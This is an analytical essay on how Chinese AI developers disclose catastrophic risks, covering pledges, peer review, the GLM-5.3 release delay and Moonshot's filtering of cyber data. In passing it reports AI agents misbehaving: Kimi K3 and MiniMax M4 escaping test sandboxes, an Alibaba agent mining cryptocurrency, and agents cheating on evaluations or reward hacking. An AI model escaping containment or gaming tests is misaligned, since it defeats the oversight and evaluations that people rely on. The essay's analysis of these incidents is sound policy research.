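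Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese rules might explain part of this difference. A developer that already trains its models to refuse illegal requests can fairly easily extend that training to requests about nerve agents, but it has no comparable training to build on for loss of control, which the Chinese national standard doesn't test for. However, Concordia's platform also covers American developers, several of which publish tests for loss of control. Chinese rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, and loss of control may be a harder problem than misuse.

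Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In its August update, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The indices had also risen the year before, by 17% to 50%, but the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable because some of the latest increase could come from changes to the tests in the new version.

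The developers did not publish any of these results. Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise that prepares for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Worrying about these risks is therefore part of its staff's job, and we can't tell from its reports whether beliefs or roles matter more. The reports do show that an organisation in Beijing can publish unflattering results about Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent by name and then launch the next version at China's main state-backed AI conference. That would be very hard to explain if Chinese companies kept quiet about catastrophic risk because the subject was forbidden. They may still have commercial reasons to keep quiet, because a bad result does more damage to a company than to the consultancy that reports it.

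Third-party evaluation in China, which also includes CAICT's largely anonymous tests, is still new. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described a growing number of Chinese organisations in the field but considered the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature, in China and everywhere else.

### People with ties to both sides

If researchers' roles affect what they publish, the effect should be easiest to see in people who write as academics and also belong to a company. Zhipu is the best place to look, because it began as a spin-off commercialising Tsinghua research, and Tang Jie holds posts at both.

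Tsinghua employs Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, but its name on the GLM-5 report made no visible difference to the report's contents. The kind of document seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. Engineers expect a report on a new model to explain how the model works and how well it scores, whether the report comes from a university or a company.

Nine months later, Zhipu helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Shanghai framework to models whose weights anyone can download. Five of the contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu. Its red and yellow lines come from the second version of the Shanghai framework, which the laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026 and which sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

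Tse and colleagues saw a weakness in the Shanghai framework's yellow zone, where the recommended measures include checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers deploy it. All three depend on the developer hosting the model. Once the weights are public, the developer's only remaining safeguard is having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo that.

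They therefore proposed a stricter test for open-weight models. Before release, the developer should retrain its own model to remove the safeguards, as a well-resourced criminal might, then measure how dangerous the result is and judge the model by that worst case. An ability that would be acceptable in a model kept on a company's own servers could be too dangerous in one that anyone can modify.

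The zones then lead to different decisions:

| Zone | Shanghai framework, July 2025 | Open-weight framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers first |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone release |

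Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, as an example of a staged release. They also say that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. Seven months earlier, the London signatories had asked developers of open-weight models to filter their training data this way.

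The document has gaps that suit a company that sells open-weight models. It discusses the benefits of openness at length before the risks, and it deliberately leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse than in a closed model, and they promise to add loss of control if such evidence appears. Their claim is debatable, because once the weights are released, nobody can shut down every copy of a dangerous system as the Oxford signatories wanted.

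The framework also contains no test results for any GLM model, although Zhipu helped write down what a careful developer should measure. But three Zhipu employees have now written in the company's name about biological threats and models that game their tests, whereas the report on GLM-5 did not discuss misuse at all.

Zhipu's chief executive had signed his first warning in March 2024, so a sudden change of mind at the top can't explain the shift. The role account explains it fairly well, since the framework was for researchers and policymakers, and Zhipu wrote it with an organisation that specialises in catastrophic risk. Beliefs may also have changed further down the company, because AI systems became much better at hacking between the two documents. Tang isn't among the contributors, so the framework is only weak evidence of his own views.

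In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that Zhipu had shared more about how it assesses risks than in the previous edition, although the reviewers still found important risks missing. But the GLM-5 report, published soon afterwards, included none of this information for the model's users.

Zhang Ya-Qin's career gives a weaker comparison. As a Tsinghua professor, he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others (*Science*, 2024), which raised concerns about systems that act and pursue goals on their own. A month earlier, the security team at Baidu, his former company, had published its article on red-teaming, which was mainly about content security.

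Professor Zhang and his former company, Baidu, were writing about AI safety at almost the same time but focused on different dangers, which is roughly what one would expect under either account. Nobody can know what Zhang would have let Baidu publish if he had still been in charge.

### Whether worried people choose the laboratories

A defender of the divided-elite account could accept most of this and reasonably reply that researchers choose where they work. Young researchers worried about engineered pandemics would apply to Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety centre or Concordia AI, while those who dismiss the risk would go to DeepSeek to build models. The laboratory's output would then reflect its researchers' beliefs, even if officials also approve of it.

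Some of the evidence supports this. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, around the time the laboratory released its framework. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks, and one of its two corresponding authors is Zeng Yi, the most outspoken of the Chinese signatories. Most of the team belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and many also work in Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng's beliefs very likely had some influence on this work.

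But attraction doesn't explain why the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is not a major producer of safety research, despite the long-standing concern of its chair, Huang Tiejun. It also doesn't easily explain differences within one institution. People at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 31 models from other developers but none from their own lab, and Zhipu put its name to both the GLM-5 report and the open-weight framework.

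These institutions are large, and their worried staff may write the risk studies while unworried colleagues write the model reports. The defender could offer this explanation, but it comes close to conceding the argument, because someone has to decide whether an institution will have a safety team, what the team will test and whether its findings belong in the report on a new model. If a company's managers decide against having a safety team, testing for these risks and publishing the findings, a worried engineer there will leave little public record.

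Researchers who change employers would provide better evidence of whether their beliefs or their roles determine what they publish. If researchers from the Shanghai laboratory's safety centre joined DeepSeek or Alibaba and their new employer began to publish similar evaluations, that would favour beliefs. If they still worried in private but their names appeared on reports about benchmark scores, that would favour roles. A first check would be to compare the public author lists of the laboratory's two studies with those of later model reports.

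## What companies publish when a pledge, a reviewer or a test result calls for it

Researchers' careers will take years to provide that kind of evidence. A quicker check is to look at what companies did when they were asked about catastrophic risk, since managers who think the risk is imaginary should have had little to say even then. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese developers were asked about it in two pledges, by a scientific journal's reviewers and by a foreign non-profit. They also had to decide what to do about worrying test results, some from their own tests.

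### Two pledges

In May 2024, two months after the scientists in Beijing proposed their red lines, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed. They promised to set their own thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

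Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand. Singer thinks the others may have stayed away for reasons other than a lack of interest.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to Singer, sixteen of them had not made such a promise before, so the other was presumably Zhipu. The pledge came from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry, and the ministry's think tank, CAICT, announced it. Companies had good reason to sign, because some of the alliance's earlier recommendations had become the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

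Parts of the two pledges are almost identical. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to make someone inside the company responsible for safety. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on taking precautions when releasing open-source models. Red lines are central to the Seoul pledge, and Singer considers this the main difference between the two. He suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI.

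In Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other members of the scientists' association, CnAISDA, presented an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which has seven commitments. Under the second, companies commit to testing models before release, giving priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making and to uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law. The sixth has a new passage on preventing the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" but does not name any field. The text does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Companies set "realistic" baselines for themselves rather than thresholds for severe risk.

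Under the fifth commitment, which bears directly on model reports, companies inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". CAICT describes the July additions as mainly about international cooperation and frontier risks, so this promise probably dates from December 2024, when DeepSeek and Alibaba signed. Because of the words "or others", DeepSeek could have met the commitment with a warning in its terms of service, but its V4 report gives no sign that the company made such a promise.

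### Whether the companies kept their promises

Elmgren, Singer and Guest judged in AI Frontiers that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. That is hard to dispute in Zhipu's case. The deadline for a safety framework was February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute still couldn't find one from Zhipu in June 2026.

Like Zhipu, Mistral signed in Seoul and had no framework in June 2026. Among the companies that published one, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) distinguishes those that said they had implemented most of it from those where the extent of implementation was unclear. By the following summer, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line. A broken promise in this field is therefore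 weak evidence that the company never believed in the danger.

A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article calls it "highly misleading". The reader says DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed how they had carried out the December 2024 pledge on a CAICT website in July 2025. The reader also objects to the claim that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments that summer, saying this round was a work plan that companies had not yet had a chance to sign.

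CAICT's announcement gives the comment some support. CAICT writes that foreign guests in Shanghai praised the results of the companies' voluntary commitments, which suggests that there were results to show them. It names only research bodies, and no companies, as presenters of the new text (CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute under the industry ministry). DeepSeek's absence from the second round therefore means less than the article implies.

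The comment doesn't refute the judgement about Seoul, though, because the July disclosures were about the Chinese commitments. A company could carry out all of those commitments and report on them honestly without ever testing whether its model helps people make weapons, so the disclosures are poor evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba had begun to document catastrophic risk.

Zhipu made two foreign governments a specific promise about severe risks. They had no power to enforce it, and Zhipu had still not kept it two years later. Chinese companies made vaguer promises to a body close to their own ministry and were reporting on them within seven months. This difference fits the role account if companies respond according to who is asking. The belief account can also explain it, because the request that Chinese companies answered barely covered catastrophe.

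Official approval of the subject probably helped. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers both the corporate commitments and a Davos speech in which one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI.

### DeepSeek's R1 paper before and after peer review

DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint about its R1 model has no safety evaluation. The closest it comes is a passing remark that R1 did worse than an older DeepSeek model on a test of factual questions in Chinese because safety training had made R1 refuse some of the questions.

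*Nature* published a revised version that September. According to an editorial in the journal, reviewers had pointed out that the manuscript lacked information about safety tests, including how easily someone could turn R1 into an unsafe model. DeepSeek's researchers responded by adding a long safety section to the supplementary material. They compared R1 with rival models on public safety benchmarks, tested it in dozens of languages and measured how well it resisted attempts to bypass its refusals. They concluded that R1 on its own was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that it became safer when DeepSeek's filters screened its input and output.

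They also added a statement on ethics and safety, acknowledging the danger that an attacker could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives. They wrote that R1's better reasoning could make such plans more practical, and that further training could remove the protections from a public model.

An attack with explosives would fall far short of what the scientists mean by a catastrophe. DeepSeek's tests measured whether R1 would answer a harmful question, not how much its help would improve an attacker's chances. The new material doesn't cover loss of control.

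Even so, the two versions make an unusually clean comparison, because the model and the company were the same and only the readers had changed. DeepSeek could produce a detailed safety evaluation within months for a prestigious journal. When it released V4 the next year, without reviewers, it again published a technical report with no section on safety. Neither a lack of specialists nor an inability to see how better reasoning makes a model more dangerous can explain the omission. Of the cases from before mid-2026, this is the best evidence for the role account. But it concerns ordinary misuse, and DeepSeek's managers might have found a question about engineered pandemics much less reasonable.

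### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

Zhipu has answered the Future of Life Institute's survey at least twice. One question in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) appears to be about plans for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) under control. Zhipu answered that it had such a plan but had not published it, and explained that it preferred not to because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI".

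Zhipu was arguing that Chinese models were too weak for the danger to arise, as Huawei's Eric Xu would a year later. Zhipu's statement is more informative because the company was explaining its own silence. It also claimed to have a plan, which suggests it didn't dismiss the risk as a baseless foreign worry. Outsiders can't check whether the plan existed or was any good. Weak models are also an odd reason to keep it secret, since a plan for controlling AGI would be most useful before anyone had built it.

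Zhipu's answers to the 2026 survey were about practices. The emergency answers that probably came from Zhipu share some wording with the 2025 questionnaire, in which companies ticked all the listed items that applied to them. Ticking a box takes less effort than describing an emergency plan, so these answers deserve less weight than a document Zhipu had written itself would.

The institute's reviewers also credited the company with measures against threats from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. Internal deployment matters for loss of control because a company's own staff usually give a new model its first access to important systems. Zhipu's report on GLM-5 does not mention such measures.

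Zhipu did not disclose everything it was asked about. In 2025, when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a whistleblower protection policy, it chose "prefer not to answer", which let it skip the rest of that section. A year later, the reviewers still could not find a whistleblowing channel. Companies generally dislike discussing how staff might report them, so this refusal has little to do with catastrophic risk specifically.

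Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the 2026 survey, and a defender of the belief account could fairly count that as silence in response to a direct request. But the survey is long, and a foreign campaign group has little power to reward a Chinese company for answering or punish it for not answering.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

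GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused most of the thirty requests that stated an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used published tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no purpose, so a criminal who left out the reason for a request would rarely have been refused.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. All these results understate how easy misuse would be, because CAISI left the model's refusals in place.

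Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached an estimate very similar to CAISI's. The agreement matters because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so readers might suspect it of exaggerating the danger or playing down the capability. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of testing, four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

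CAISI also noted that Zhipu had reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards when it launched GLM-5.2. In February, the company had advertised GLM-5's CyberGym score. Zhipu therefore disclosed less about the hacking ability of the stronger model, and what the public did know about it came from two foreign governments.

### GLM-5.3

Two months later, on 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for about two weeks on safety grounds. No Chinese developer was previously known to have done this. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu wanted the time to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. A small group of partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions.

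Zhipu explained in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training, the stage in which a developer trains an existing base model on particular kinds of task. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. The table shows Zhipu's published results, though the February figure for GLM-5 may come from a different test set-up.

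| Test | GLM-5 (February) | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws, % | 43.2 | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack, % | Not reported | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | Not reported | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

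(Reuters attributes the Fable 5 figures to Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards.)

CyberGym, the test whose score made the headlines, hardly separates the best models now, because their scores are so close. The other two rows are a better guide to danger. Zhipu had more than doubled its model's score on ExploitBench in two months and more than tripled the number of attacks it completed on ExploitGym, though the American models remained well ahead. Zhipu's score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 is close to CAISI's 21.4, which is a reason to trust Zhipu's figures.

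Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Zhipu's heading for this part of the card, "Emergent Cyber Capability", therefore seems too generous, because it might suggest that the skill appeared by accident, though the company may well have been surprised by how fast the skill grew.

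Zhipu said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and that it screened risky requests and monitored what the model did. Of these protections, only the trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy. According to Axios, Zhipu conceded in its announcement that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model.

Zhipu has since released the weights. Their download page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions of the model. The two-week delay gave defenders a short head start and Zhipu some time for tests, but it did not limit what people could do with the model after the release.

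The GLM-5.3 model card, which a programmer would consult before using the model, includes the hacking scores and the remark about unexpected growth. It omits the delay, the safeguards and the results of the security assessments, and it doesn't mention biological risk or loss of control. For technical detail, it refers readers to the February report on GLM-5.

The card's footnotes contain signs of awkward behaviour. Zhipu blocked most internet addresses during the hacking tests and removed files that might give away the answers, "to prevent the agent from cheating". In another test it checked for unauthorised downloads. Zhipu mentions the cheating only to show that its scores are fair, but an evaluator interested in loss of control would want to know how often the model tried to cheat and how.

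### Why Zhipu held the weights back

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed release of weights "with safety considerations" before. He took this case as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Wagner follows the field closely, but his employer is not impartial about Zhipu, since the two wrote a framework on open-weight models together that November.

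The delay was also good advertising for Zhipu, since it invited comparison with Anthropic, which had already restricted its Mythos models because they were so good at hacking. Zhipu borrowed some of the language of Anthropic's restricted-access programme and presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which Zhipu opened with the announcement. The company offered to scan other projects for flaws and argued that small security teams should have the same tools as large ones.

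Some customers want a model that is good at hacking. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models had refused to help. An announcement that a model's hacking skill is dangerous therefore also advertises the model.

The role account applies here only if there is evidence that someone asked Zhipu to speak before it did. Zhipu was under some pressure, since two governments had just published tests of GLM-5.2 and Axios reports that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. But no known rule or official in China or abroad required Zhipu to hold the weights back. The delay is therefore the kind of voluntary disclosure that, as in the earlier worked example, should raise a reader's estimate of how likely it is that a company's leaders are concerned.

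It also fits the milder belief account, in which Chinese developers will report dangers once their models are strong enough to pose them. In 2025 Zhipu gave the weakness of its models as a reason not to publish its plans, and in 2026 it spoke up when one of them approached the best American models. GLM-5.2 is harder to reconcile with this account. It was already as good at hacking as a leading American model from four months earlier, yet Zhipu reported no cyber results for it, so if the company was waiting for its models to become dangerous, its threshold was very high.

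### DeepSeek's agents and Moonshot's training data

DeepSeek's nearest equivalent in 2026 was the paper on untrustworthy AI agents that Liang Wenfeng co-wrote. Concordia AI's 15 October newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents, which may come from the same paper.

Reward hacking resembles loss of control on a small and usually harmless scale, since in both cases a system pursues something other than what its developers wanted. It is also a product defect, because customers have no use for an agent that fakes a passing test instead of fixing the program. DeepSeek would therefore have had reason to study it even if nobody there had ever worried about AI escaping human control.

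Moonshot went further than a warning and changed how it trained a model. The company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and announced that it had removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). The weights were due by 4 November.

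Moonshot measured the effect of these precautions by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without them. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. This comparison is better designed than any evidence in Zhipu's announcement, because it shows both what the precautions achieved and their drawbacks. The effect was small, however, and K3.1 Pro still did better than the model it replaced, so the precautions slowed the growth of Moonshot's models' hacking ability but did not reverse it.

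Filtering training data still works after the weights are released, unlike most of the safeguards on GLM-5.3. The London signatories asked for it in April, though with biology in mind.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit depends on other companies' models as well as its own. If an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot could release a more capable one too and still meet this aim. There is some logic in that, because an open model adds less danger when a stronger one is already available, but access to the strongest closed models is restricted, unlike access to open ones.

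Moonshot faced more outside pressure than Zhipu did. In July CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. They also found that K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it. In August the American firm Frontier Security announced that K3 had escaped from a closed test environment through a network misconfiguration in the British institute's software, according to RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026).

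A week before the launch of K3.1 Pro, the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft may be one reason Moonshot publicised its filter. An open-weight model is available abroad as soon as it is released, so a Chinese company had a new motive to show that its model was not a hacking tool. The draft can't be the original reason for the filter, because a developer has to choose its training data well before the model is finished.

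### Why hacking and not biology

By the end of 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax had all published specific information on how well their models could hack. None of them is known to have published comparable results on whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Two recent policy documents, DeepSeek's risk framework of December 2026 and the framework for open-weight models that Zhipu helped write, do mention biology, but they describe what a careful company should watch for rather than report findings about the companies' own models.

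Companies have published limited information about loss of control. MiniMax disclosed that its M4 model could break out of a closed test environment, Alibaba's researchers described an agent that mined cryptocurrency, and DeepSeek has worked on agents that cheat. In each case the company reported a technical fault or a breach of its own security. None of the three is known to have published a planned test of whether a model would resist being switched off or hide its abilities from evaluators.

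This is partly because hacking is easy to measure. A benchmark can check automatically whether an attack worked, but testing for biological risk takes specialists and perhaps a human uplift trial. Researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control.

The other part is commercial. A high hacking score attracts customers, but there is no similar market for a model that can troubleshoot pathogen production, so a company that published such a result would get only bad publicity. Several American developers risk the same publicity and publish biological evaluations anyway, though their safety frameworks and approaching legal deadlines gave them a reason to.

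In July, American testers at CAISI criticised the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in two areas, hacking and biology. Five weeks later Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 with new hacking scores, new safeguards against hacking and restricted access to hacking functions. Neither press reports of the launch nor the model card mentions biology. Zhipu may have been working on GLM-5.3's safeguards since before July, so the announcement was not necessarily a response to CAISI. But if outside criticism were enough to prompt disclosure, Zhipu would probably have said something about biological risk too.

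Companies that regarded catastrophic risk as a foreign fantasy would not have delayed a release, filtered their training data or published an unflattering comparison of their own models, so the strong form of the belief account doesn't fit this evidence. A narrower form could still be right. Chinese developers may have come to believe in the danger from hacking, which they can see in their own test results, while still thinking of engineered pandemics and runaway AI as remote. CAICT and the Ministry of State Security rank the dangers in roughly the same way.

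The role account, if it is a claim about incentives, explains the same pattern without assuming anything about what the companies believe. On this reading, Chinese developers document a danger when a regulator, a journal or a customer rewards them for it, and they tick a box or don't answer when the request comes from someone with nothing to offer. Hacking is the danger with the greatest rewards and the cheapest tests. This seems to me the better of the two explanations, mainly because DeepSeek wrote about dangerous capabilities for *Nature* and then dropped the subject from its next major report, when its beliefs had no obvious reason to change.

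Biological tests could show whether companies have held back because they doubt the risk or because no regulator has asked. If a Chinese regulator began to ask for these tests and companies published serious ones within a few months, as they did with labels for AI-written text, that would be strong evidence that disbelief had not been holding them back. Zhipu's response would be the most informative, because three of its employees have already helped set out how to run such a test on an open-weight model.
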